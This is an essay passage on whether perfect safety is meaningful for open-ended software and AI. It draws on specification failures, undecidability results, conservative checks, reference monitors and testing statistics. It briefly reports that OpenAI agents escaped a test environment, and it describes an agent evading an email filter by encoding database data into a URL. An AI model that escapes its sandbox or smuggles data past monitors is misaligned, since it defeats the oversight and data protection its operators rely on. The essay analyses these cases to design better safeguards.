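The second premise is too strong as it stands, because many new problems bring old harms. People knew about death, injury, theft and the loss of secrets long before computers, but a list of these harms doesn't show how a program's actions might lead to them. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, separated the two matters in a draft, *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), using the example of a program that controls landings at an airport. He calls a specification illocutionary if it relates the program's inputs to its outputs, for example "clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway". A perlocutionary specification describes the effect in the world, for example that the aircraft land safely.

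The specification "the aircraft land safely" can stay the same for decades, but to derive it from the program's outputs, engineers need a theory of how pilots obey, how radios fail and which aircraft fly without using the system. McCarthy thought that mathematics could connect a specification of the outputs to one of their effects in the world wherever such a theory exists. People can build and improve the theory for a control tower, which does one job, but an assistant may next have to wind up an estate or order chemicals, so they would need a theory of every activity it might enter. The second premise is therefore more secure as a claim about behaviour, namely that any list of forbidden program behaviours written beforehand leaves out some that a new problem makes harmful.

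The third premise is true by definition, but it doesn't establish how long new problems will keep appearing. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, an AI agent trained in simulated worlds with 25 billion possible tasks. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so they call it open-ended only for that period. If people also stop bringing new problems to a system, the list of dangerous behaviours could eventually be complete, although nobody could be sure that it was.

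These corrections support a narrower conclusion than "perfect safety is meaningless". At any given time, engineers can write a specification and a program can meet it perfectly. A new problem may then make the specification inadequate, which changes the target. The stronger reading is right about any target that engineers could prove or test a program against. The milder reading fits better for a general goal such as "nobody gets hurt", which stays clear even as the ways to fail multiply.

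### Correct programs and partial models

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. Officers judged an attack unlikely, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The system's designers knew that a false alarm could be catastrophic, but they had not considered that the moon could cause one.

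Smith, then a researcher at Xerox and Stanford, opens his paper with this incident and argues that a proof of correctness would not have prevented it. A program works with a model of the world, and every model leaves things out. A medical program may model a patient's weight and ignore the patient's taste in music. A proof compares the program with a specification based on the same model, so it can't show that the model omits something important. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

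Even a very short specification can fail to capture its purpose. Smith imagines a program that must factor a number C by finding A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is useless. If the programmer forbids the answer 1, the program may return −1 and −14. A specification for a physical product can never list every requirement, so people rely on common sense to fill the gaps. For example, a buyer can specify a refrigerator's temperature, power consumption and price, but forget to say that it must not fling projectiles when somebody opens the door.

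Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, disputes Smith's drastic conclusion about verification. There is good reason to resist it, because a proof that removes every mismatch between program and specification leaves fewer ways to fail, even if the specification is incomplete. Smith himself granted that proofs are useful and that people, too, think with partial models. He also recognised that models work better in some domains than in others. They work best in what the computer scientist Terry Winograd called systematic domains, such as warehouse stock or flight paths, where the relevant objects and relations are regular and known in advance, and they work badly for negotiations. Open-endedness makes safety harder because it takes software outside systematic domains.

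The philosopher James Fetzer made a more sweeping argument in *Program Verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about running programs, which are physical causes. He concluded that a guarantee of how a program will perform is "not even a theoretical possibility". Ten computer scientists replied in a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), that he had attacked a straw man, because verification researchers did not promise absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer answered that leading figures in the field, including Tony Hoare, had promised such guarantees.

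The logician Jon Barwise settled most of the dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) by treating verification as applied mathematics. He pointed out that when people model something physical, their theorems are strictly about the model, and they can trust the results as far as they have evidence that the model fits. Models of computers fit rather well, but models of users and surroundings fit much worse, and Barwise saw the serious danger in situations and uses that the builders had failed to anticipate.

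Fetzer's argument does little to support the case against an ideal, since it applies to a sorting routine as much as to an assistant. In the dispute that followed, Barwise's article cited Hoare's claim that the consequences of running a program "in any given environment" follow, in principle, from its text, but left out those four words. The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to restore them. This point is more useful than Fetzer's because nobody can specify the environment of an open-ended system in advance.

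Nancy Leveson, a system safety specialist who had signed the letter against Fetzer, later came to a view close to Smith's. In a column quoted by Edgar Daylight, she wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements" and that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent.

### Driving in an open context

Engineers of automated cars call public roads an open context because nobody can list everything that may happen on them. The standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the car is broken, such as when a camera misreads a reflection. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers change the design to address known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones through analysis, testing and observation on the road until they judge the remaining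 risk acceptable.

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2020) calls the distance between what people intend an autonomous system to do and what they manage to specify the "semantic gap". It attributes the gap partly to the complexity of the system's surroundings and partly to the decisions that people hand over to the system. To address the same difficulty, *On the Validation of Complex Systems Operating in Open Contexts* (Poddey and colleagues, 2019) proposes repeating development and validation so that each cycle can take in newly discovered conditions.

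A self-driving car has a fixed purpose, even though its developers cannot list every situation it will meet. They know from the start that it must not hit anyone, and they can count collisions per million kilometres before and after a change. This measure works because each kilometre poses much the same problem as the last, which is not true of the requests people make to a general assistant.

### The Warsaw overrun

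On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw during a storm and ran off the end of the runway, killing one of the pilots and a passenger. The braking software had followed its specification. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) sets out the braking rules and the sequence of events.

An A320 slows down in three ways. Panels on the wings, called ground spoilers, rise to destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and the wheels have brakes. Spoilers or reversers that deploy in flight can bring an aircraft down, so the designers allowed them to operate only on the ground. They had to define "on the ground" in terms of what sensors could measure:

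- The spoilers needed either a load of at least 6,300 kg on each main landing gear or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both.
- The reversers needed the shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears.
- The wheel brakes, in their main mode, needed the wheels on both sides to be turning fast enough.

Earlier crews had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, and the pilots approached about 20 knots faster than the recommended minimum. They also had a tailwind, which was still 18 knots at touchdown. The right landing gear touched the runway 770 metres from its start, and the left touched nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. During those nine seconds the aircraft was on the runway in the ordinary sense, but it did not meet the conditions in the software. The pilot tried the wheel brakes, found that they didn't work and asked his colleague for help.

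When the left gear touched down, the spoilers and reversers started at once. The wheel brakes started about four seconds later, by which time the aircraft would have covered about 300 metres. Water on the runway then reduced the tyres' grip. The A320 left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond it.

The commission put the crew's decisions first among the causes and named the design of the braking system as a contributing factor. The specification was therefore not the only cause of the deaths, but it did make two means of braking unavailable when the pilots needed them. The crew manual's description of the brakes was also ambiguous and incomplete, as Ladkin found when rewriting it in a formal notation.

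Landing in bad weather is one of the oldest problems in aviation, and everyone knew that an overrun was a harm. The designers still didn't foresee how a reasonable safeguard against one accident would contribute to another. They could correct the rule afterwards because aircraft keep landing in much the same way. In an open-ended system, each new task can bring the same kind of mistake, and correcting it for one task may not help with the next.

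### What designers can specify once and for all

The strongest objection to the argument from missing specifications is that some guarantees hold whatever problem a program is solving. Memory safety is the best-known example. A memory-safe program never reads or writes memory outside the areas set aside for the data it is using, and never uses an area after releasing it. In the file-delivery program, memory safety would have stopped the overlong file name from overwriting the recipient's address. The same rule protects a browser, a game or an assistant, and nobody has to know what the program is for. Languages such as Rust enforce the rule in all code except passages the programmer has marked as exempt.

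These guarantees have removed a large share of serious vulnerabilities. According to Google, memory-safety faults made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, after the company had begun writing most new code in memory-safe languages. In November 2025 it reported that the share had fallen below 20% for the first time. The yearly number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so the share did not shrink only because other faults became more common. Google also estimated that Android's Rust code had about 0.2 such vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 in its older C and C++ code. The difference is enormous, but the exact ratio means little because the Rust estimate rests on a single fault in about five million lines, which the developers fixed before release.

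Memory-safety faults also tend to be more dangerous than other faults. In 2022 they accounted for 36% of Android's vulnerabilities but 86% of those rated critical. Microsoft and Chrome's developers had earlier attributed about 70% of serious vulnerabilities to these faults.

So part of safety has fixed requirements, and engineers can approach it in the ordinary sense, by reducing violations towards zero. The argument's conclusion holds only for the rest. In Android, the rest now makes up more than four fifths of reported vulnerabilities, including missing permission checks and other logic errors. Memory safety can't prevent these, because the program does exactly what the programmer wrote. For example, a file-delivery program written in Rust can still send the salary list to the wrong person when two people are named Kim.

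Isolation between programs has a similar limit. Designers can specify once and for all that no program may touch another's data without permission, and they have proved that seL4 enforces this rule. But they can't decide in advance which permissions to grant, because the right ones depend on the task. A browser can keep a fraudulent website from reading the user's bank page, but if the user types the bank password into the fraudulent site, the site gets it without breaking any boundary.

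### "Do nothing irreversible" and "ask first"

A designer might try to cover the remaining harms with a rule that applies to any problem, such as "do nothing irreversible." This rule seems to need no list of tasks, since a mistake that people can undo is rarely a disaster.

To apply the rule, the designer has to decide what must be reversible. Every action uses electricity and time that nobody can get back, so a literal ban on irreversible actions would forbid everything. If the rule covers only the user's files, it allows the assistant to send an email even though the recipient can't unread it. If it also covers what other people learn, the assistant can send almost nothing. Inaction can be irreversible too, as when an assistant lets an insurance policy lapse the day before a fire. The designer must therefore still choose which changes matter, and a new problem may involve one that nobody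 thought to include.

"Ask first" leaves that choice to a person, but it does not settle which steps need a question, whom to ask, or how much the person must understand for a yes to count as permission. An assistant that asks about each of 200 steps would take 50 minutes of its user's time at 15 seconds a question, and the user would soon stop reading. To ask only about the risky steps, it would need a way to recognise them, which is the missing specification. Hughes and colleagues add that informed oversight becomes harder as a system's products become more complex, because people have to understand what a product means before they can direct the system.

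Human judgement can still be a valuable safeguard. At Thule, officers who knew where Khrushchev was had information the warning system lacked. At Warsaw, the pilots knew they were on the runway, but the software did not let them deploy the spoilers and thrust reversers. The designers had good reason to restrict the pilots' control, because a pilot can also deploy these by mistake in the air. Always letting people decide would have helped at Warsaw, but it would have removed the protection against that mistake on every other flight.

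## What undecidability rules out and what it leaves possible

Designers can define some bad events, such as memory errors, exactly and without regard to what a program is for. Even then, no general method can tell which programs will ever cause them. Logicians have known the mathematics behind this limit since 1936, and several recent papers use it to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of very capable software. But the limit applies only to methods that must judge every possible program correctly, which people who want safe software rarely need.

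### Why no procedure can sort all programs

In this example, a program is safe if it never wipes the user's disk, whatever its input and however long it runs. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program and in finite time, whether the program is safe, so the question is undecidable.

The proof starts from the halting problem: will a given program ever stop on a given input? In 1936 Alan Turing proved an equivalent question undecidable. The argument for halting takes three steps:

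1. Suppose a procedure H always reports correctly whether a program stops on an input.
2. Write a program G that reads the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text. If H reports that it stops, G runs forever. If H reports that it runs forever, G stops.
3. Run G on its own text. Whatever H reports about G, G does the opposite, so H is wrong. H therefore can't exist.

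A sorter for safe programs would make H possible after all:

1. Take any program M and any input w.
2. Write a new program with two instructions: run M on w in a closed simulation, and when that has finished, wipe the disk.
3. The simulation can't touch the real disk, so the new program wipes the disk if M stops on w, and is safe if M runs forever.
4. A correct verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether M stops. A sorter would give that verdict for every M and w, which would solve the halting problem.

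According to Kang and Kim, this argument requires that at least one program can cause the bad event, and that running a computation beforehand neither causes nor prevents it. Both conditions hold for wiping a disk. The argument also assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example that fits in a few lines of code. The program checks the even numbers from 4 upward and does the forbidden thing if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture (1742) is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so certifying it as safe would prove the conjecture. Pérez-Acle ran the program for a million steps without incident. A similar program, built on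 the false claim that every square is below one million, did the forbidden thing at step 1,001.

A certificate for the Goldbach program would also have to prove the right statement. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) presents a formal statement that looks like Goldbach's conjecture but uses subtraction whose result can't go below zero. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy it for every even number from 6 upwards, and its proof passed all six automated checks.

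### Refuting safety and establishing it

Write Viol(P, x, s) for the statement that program P, given input x, has caused the bad event within s steps. Anyone can check this statement for a particular x and s by running the program for s steps. Safety and its opposite then have different forms:

P is unsafe: for some x and some s, Viol(P, x, s)

P is safe: for every x and every s, not Viol(P, x, s)

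One harmful run proves that a program is unsafe, but no finite number of harmless runs proves that it is safe, because infinitely many other cases remain untested. Kang and Kim point out that an attacker therefore needs only one input that works and can confirm it by trying it, while a defender has to show that every input is safe.

A tester with unlimited time could find a violation in every unsafe program by running it on more and more inputs for more and more steps. If the program is safe, the search never ends, and the tester can never tell whether a later run will be harmful.

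Kang and Kim prove that even an AI model that chose test cases cleverly couldn't overcome this. Their proof covers any computable method for proposing test inputs, with any computable rule for how many to try on each program. The verdict "unsafe" is correct whenever a test causes the bad event, but infinitely many unsafe programs will still get the verdict "no violation found". If there were only finitely many, a procedure with those exceptions written into it would be a perfect sorter, even if nobody knew which exceptions to write, and a perfect sorter is impossible. A better method of choosing tests still finds more violations with the same number of tests, which can matter a great deal in practice.

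### Earlier results on the same limit

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice generalised Turing's result by proving that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. One example, from *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), is whether a program ever outputs the letter X. Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines. Practical checks therefore replace a question about behaviour with a stricter question about text.

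Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman found the same limit in access control in 1976. An operating system records who may do what with each file, and its commands can change those records, for example when an owner shares a file. An administrator might want to know whether any sequence of commands could give a payroll clerk the right to read medical records. The three researchers proved that no procedure can answer such questions for every set of commands. Their proof uses commands that make the records imitate a general-purpose computer and that grant the right only if the computation stops.

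The question is decidable for a narrower set of rules called the take-grant model, in which a program can take rights from another program, or grant rights to it, only if it already has permission to do so. Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder showed in 1977 that the time needed to answer the question in this model grows in proportion to the size of the system. Designers can therefore avoid undecidability by choosing simpler rules for passing on rights.

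Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no detector can correctly classify every program as a virus or not. He described a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector reports no virus.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) applies the halting argument to a hypothetical AI system far more intelligent than any human. The paper assumes that people could define harm perfectly, and considers a program that runs a computation and then harms humans. The program reaches the harmful step only if the computation halts, so no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether harm will result.

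The paper's title overstates its result, because its definition of containment is very strict. Under that definition, a control strategy must stop the system whenever there is reason to predict harm and let it act in every other case. A cautious controller that also blocks some harmless actions does not qualify, even if it keeps everyone safe. The theorem therefore rules out only containment that never blocks anything harmless.

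### Rulebooks for a gatekeeper

Pérez-Acle, a researcher at Universidad San Sebastián in Chile, asks what a gatekeeper can achieve if it has to judge an AI assistant's programs by their code. The gatekeeper uses one rulebook for admitting programs and another for refusing them. Each verdict needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For example, a certificate that a program does the forbidden thing could be the number of steps after which it does so.

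He considers three rules separately, and proves that no pair of rulebooks can be both correct and complete for any of them:

| Rule | Can certificates expose every violation? | Can they confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never do the forbidden thing | Yes | No |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The secrecy rule is harder because it compares two runs. Suppose a program publishes a 0 when the secret is "yes" and has so far published nothing when the secret is "no". This may be a leak, or the second run may be about to publish a 0 too. For the rule about answers, the gatekeeper would need to know that every future request will get a reply. A request that has had no reply so far may still get one.

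Pérez-Acle also proves that certificates can confirm a rule about visible behaviour for all compliant programs exactly when a finite record of events can settle the rule for good. "Publish a signed statement before acting" is one such rule. He advises rule-writers to use this form where they can. Such a rule doesn't replace a prohibition, though, because a program can publish the statement and then wipe the disk.

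Every correct rulebook also leaves out a safe program that is only slightly longer than the procedure for checking its certificates. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and does the forbidden thing if it finds one. A correct rulebook can't contain such a certificate, so the program searches forever and never does the forbidden thing. Pérez-Acle built these programs for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters. Each program needed fewer than 950 additional characters, and no checker certified the program written against it.

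This result is less serious for gatekeepers than it sounds, because a rulebook that rejects a safe program may still admit another program that does the same job. For example, the omitted program has no visible effect, and neither does an idle loop, which a rulebook can easily admit.

Gatekeepers don't usually have to admit every safe program anyway. Let P be the set of all safe programs, O the set of programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, and A the set it actually admits. The gatekeeper meets its obligations without admitting anything unsafe if

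O ⊆ A ⊆ P

which means that A includes everything in O and nothing outside P. Pérez-Acle's admission theorem states that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some decidable set A lies between O and P. If O contains every safe program, there is no such set. But if O contains only programs of some easily recognised form, the gatekeeper can admit those and refuse all others.

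### What a time limit buys and costs

A time limit makes the question decidable. If only the first T steps count, the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps in isolation and see what it does. Many systems already impose such limits. The Ethereum blockchain, for instance, charges for each step of a transaction and stops the transaction when its budget runs out.

A gatekeeper that is always right about whether a program is safe for its first T steps can't be much faster than running the program for those steps. Pérez-Acle proves this with a program that runs the gatekeeper's own procedure on itself. If the verdict is "safe", the program does the forbidden thing, and otherwise it does nothing, so any verdict that arrives well before step T is wrong.

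His simulations tested eight gatekeepers on programs written against them in this way, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that simulated every step was always right, and the other seven were always wrong, including one that simulated half the steps and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation.

Real computers have finite memory, which makes the original question decidable too, but usually only in principle. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so if it runs for more than 2ᵐ steps without new input, it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself. But even 300 bits, less than 40 bytes, allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

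### How often ordinary programs cause trouble

To find out how common the problem is, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe. He then tested each program for a fixed number of steps and counted the unsafe ones that passed.

An eight-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with four instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. For the longest programs, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole collection, and longer tests missed none. Longer programs needed longer tests, but most violations came early.

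Longer testing didn't fix every error with the secrecy rule. With any limit of 64 steps or more, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on their length. In the longest tests, every wrongly rejected program published the same endless sequence whatever the secret was, but at a speed that depended on the secret, so one run had always published more than the other when the test stopped.

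Pérez-Acle also measured how many safe programs a very simple check rejects. He used small models with three, four or five states, which he could classify exactly. The check rejects any model that contains a forbidden operation, even in a part that never runs. It rejected 28% of the safe three-state models and 53% of the safe five-state ones. The corresponding check for secrecy, which forbids publishing anything, rejected 65% and 89%. A better check could have classified every model correctly, so undecidability didn't cause these rejections.

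He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical", and he doesn't claim that the figures describe real AI agents. The low miss rates may make short tests look more reliable than they are, because he excluded programs whose behavior he couldn't determine, and some of those might cause harm very late. Hostile programs also differ from random ones, because an attacker can easily write a program that wipes the disk on a date next year, which will pass any test that doesn't change the clock.

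### Why perfect safety remains possible

The halting argument shows that no single procedure can decide whether any given program is safe, but it doesn't show that every program is unsafe or that nobody can prove a particular one safe. Kang and Kim compare this to mathematics, where no procedure can decide which statements have proofs, yet mathematicians keep proving theorems. A proof by invariant can cover every run of a program, subject to the usual assumptions about the checker, the theory, the definitions and the model.

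The busy beaver problem shows that people can solve particular cases of an undecidable problem. The task is to find the largest number of steps that a simple abstract machine with a given number of states can run before it stops, and no procedure can do this for every number of states. In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty by citing about 40 five-state machines that nobody had been able to classify. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof that the maximum is 47,176,870 steps.

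Any given consistent theory leaves some safe programs without a proof of safety. If every safe program had one, a program could sort safe programs from harmful ones by searching for a proof of safety and a harmful run at the same time. One of the searches would always succeed, which would contradict undecidability. But engineers choose which programs to write, and can avoid those whose safety they can't prove. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) reports that Airbus used the verified compiler CompCert to improve the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12%, so proof doesn't always reduce performance.

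Undecidability gives little support to the stronger reading of Duettmann and colleagues' claim, that open-ended software has no clear ideal of safety. Once the bad event is defined exactly, the ideal is clear: the program never causes it. Every program either meets this ideal or doesn't, even if nobody can find out whether it does.

### Checks that reject some safe programs

A conservative check never accepts an unsafe program, but it rejects some safe ones. Type systems, which programmers use every day, are checks of this kind. They sort values into kinds, such as numbers and text, and the compiler rejects any program that might combine them wrongly. If a program contains the instruction "if 1 is greater than 2, divide the name Kim by 5", the compiler may reject it even though the division would never happen. The programmer then deletes or rewrites the line.

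Kang and Kim note that a compiler can check a safety rule only if someone has expressed the rule as a type or supplied a proof that the program obeys it. Nobody had done either for the test environment that OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026.

Linux uses a conservative check for eBPF programs, which are small extensions that run inside its kernel, for example to filter network traffic. Before a program runs, a verifier follows the possible paths through its code and tracks the range of values each variable can take. It rejects the program unless it can establish that every memory access stays within bounds and that the program ends. It also rejects programs that would take too long to analyse. Programmers often get a rejected program accepted by adding an explicit test that the verifier can follow. A fault in the verifier can break the guarantee. In 2020 the security researcher Manfred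 Paul used one to take control of a Linux system at the hacking contest Pwn2Own.

With proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, the supplier of a program attaches a proof that it is safe. The recipient only has to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one. Pérez-Acle points out that this method still excludes infinitely many safe programs that have no proof to attach. For most suppliers, the effort of finding a proof is the greater obstacle.

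### Machines built to halt

Melo and colleagues, at Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology, apply the same approach to AI. They accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system always behaves acceptably, and conclude that developers should build systems from parts and operations with proven properties. They particularly want every system to reach a final state after a limited number of steps.

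An ordinary neural network already computes each output in a fixed number of steps. If its input has L bits, someone could check all 2ᴸ inputs, but this quickly becomes impractical as L grows. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter, in which a second program, the judge, examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a fixed output that it accepts. The combined system only produces outputs that the judge accepts, but it needs more computing time and gives some less useful answers. They admit that the main difficulty is defining the judge.

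Halting alone doesn't make safety decidable. If the Goldbach program is changed to read one even number, check only that number and stop, it halts on every input, but knowing whether any input triggers the forbidden act still requires settling Goldbach's conjecture. The argument that halting makes safety decidable works only if the length of the input is also limited, as in Melo and colleagues' example.

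An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), discusses another difficulty, which arises when a model runs in a loop. An AI agent calls its model repeatedly and may never stop, even if each call does. A judge that examines one output at a time also can't detect harm that arises only from a sequence of outputs, such as two harmless-looking messages that each contain half of a password. The earlier version proposes a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state, and suggests about 32 such states so that specialists can examine each one.

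Melo and colleagues describe 2⁸⁰ steps as a manageable limit. At a billion steps a second, that many would take about 38 million years, so exhaustive checking would need a far lower limit. They acknowledge that a time limit reduces what the system can do, and that making alignment decidable doesn't make a system aligned.

### Whether an open-ended system fits inside these limits

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that restricted classes of programs would not help contain a superintelligence. They think it would need a general-purpose programming language, and the state of the world as its input, to help with epidemics or climate change.

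But a monitor can restrict programs without taking anything away from the safe ones. It stops a program just before the program would do the forbidden thing. If the monitor works, any program run inside it is safe. A guarded Goldbach program, for example, can search indefinitely without endangering the disk. If the original program was already safe, the monitor never intervenes and the program's behavior is unchanged. Every safe program therefore has a guarded equivalent, even if nobody can prove the original safe.

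This doesn't contradict Pérez-Acle's theorems, which are about admitting or refusing a program without changing it. In *The Two Boundaries* (2026), McCann, who works at the company Mashin, recommends much the same design for AI agents. In his design, an agent's code can compute anything but can't act on the outside world directly. It has to submit each action as a structured request, such as "send this file to this address", and a gate checks whether the agent has the necessary permission. Checking a request is decidable even though predicting the agent's behavior isn't.

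Someone still has to establish that the monitor works. As Kang and Kim explain, a monitor replaces a question about the program with the question of whether every route to the outside passes through the monitor. This is an improvement because engineers can design the monitor to be simple and prove its properties once, while the programs it monitors keep changing.

Monitors can enforce only some rules. A monitor can detect a command to wipe the disk, but it can't make a program answer a request. It also can't always detect a leak. McCann describes an agent whose outgoing emails pass through a filter for sensitive information. The agent gets round the filter by putting data from a database into a web address and opening that address in a browser. Checking every web request would guard this route too, but the monitor would still have to distinguish an encoded secret from an ordinary address.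 It could allow only a fixed list of websites, but the agent would then be less useful for research.

An open-ended system can operate within strict limits without losing its ability to take on new problems, provided that a monitor can recognise forbidden events just before they happen. The system loses more usefulness when the monitor can't reliably determine what an action means and blocks every doubtful case. A monitor also doesn't protect against harms its rules don't cover.

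### Claims of a general conflict between safety and generality

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no verifier for AGI, meaning systems with broad abilities rather than a narrow specialism, can be sound (never approving an unsafe system), complete (approving every safe one) and fast all at once. The argument does not rule out conservative checks, which give up completeness on purpose.

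In reply to Melo and colleagues, he accepts that someone could check one fixed, finite system, but argues that a guarantee must cover every finite configuration the system might later take. He cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every logical statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. But the theorem again rules out only a method that works for all statements. People can still prove particular statements for structures of every size, for example that a sorting routine works for lists of any length.

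His most ambitious claim is that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. He models self-modification as a rule Φ that turns each version x of a program into the next, Φ(x). He assumes that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and proves that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether the update will preserve its status as safe or unsafe.

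The conclusion doesn't follow, because developers can choose an update rule without this defect. Suppose the system adopts a new version only if it comes with a checked proof that the version is safe, and otherwise keeps the old one. Then two facts are enough:

The first version is safe.

If x is safe, then Φ(x) is safe.

By induction, every later version is safe, even if the system keeps changing forever. Gumbau Mezquita discusses proof-carrying code and similar methods, but argues that each gives up the generality of the update rule, a limit on verification time, or the exactness of the guarantee. The rule described here does give up some generality, since the system has to do without safe improvements for which nobody finds a proof, but this is a much smaller loss than having to stop changing.

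*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable and unpredictable behavior. Some questions about a system that can run any program are undecidable, but others are easy to answer. For example, nobody can predict everything such a system will compute, but we can predict that it won't send any emails if its computer has no network connection.

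Gumbau Mezquita also thinks it is pointless to have one AI system supervise another, because an adequate supervisor would need to be just as general and so would need its own supervisor. This holds if the supervisor must predict the other system's behavior without help. But if the system must supply a proof of safety with every change, the supervisor only has to check the proof, and a program of a few hundred lines can do that no matter how capable the system that found the proof is.

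## What a record without failures can show

Most software has no safety proof, so people judge it largely by its record. A long record without failures is good evidence that failures are rare in the work the software has been doing, but much weaker evidence that they are extremely rare or that the software will handle new kinds of work.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a program fails on each demand with probability p, whatever happened on earlier demands. It gets through one demand with probability 1 − p, and through n demands with probability

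P(no failure in n demands) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A record of n successes without a failure is evidence against any failure rate p high enough to make such a record unlikely. Testers usually set the threshold at a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for n gives almost exactly 3/p when p is small, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that the file-delivery program sends fewer than one file in 1,000 to the wrong person, testers need about 3,000 deliveries without a mistake.

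The 95% means that a program that makes a mistake once in 1,000 deliveries, or more often, would pass the test at most one time in 20. The probability that a program that has passed makes mistakes less often than that also depends on how plausible such a low rate was before the test.

The same rule applies when testers check whether an AI model gives harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174, at 95% confidence. The largest test set it reviews has 2,100 prompts, which would lower the limit to one in 701 if none produced a harmful answer. A model at that limit would still give about 14,000 harmful answers to ten million such prompts.

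### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that this target is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

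By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the software fails at most once per billion hours. That would take about 340,000 years with a single copy running. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered an even stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, testers would wait an average of more than a million years for a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

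Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli took data on a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six repairs, and assumed further repairs would help at the same rate. The program would need 23 repairs to reach their target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

Even that optimistically assumes steady progress. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between its 40th and 130th failures, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and in some old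 systems the next repair was as likely to make the system worse as better.

Running several separately written versions and letting them vote doesn't avoid the problem, because the versions can fail together. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Butler and Finelli note that if joint failures occur once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably reveal none. Testers could therefore easily and wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently.

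These limits are less severe for software that rarely has to act. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, meeting Butler and Finelli's target takes only 1.3 years of testing. They doubted that many critical systems were like this, since systems that receive inputs infrequently usually do more work on each one.

### Even odds of lasting as long again

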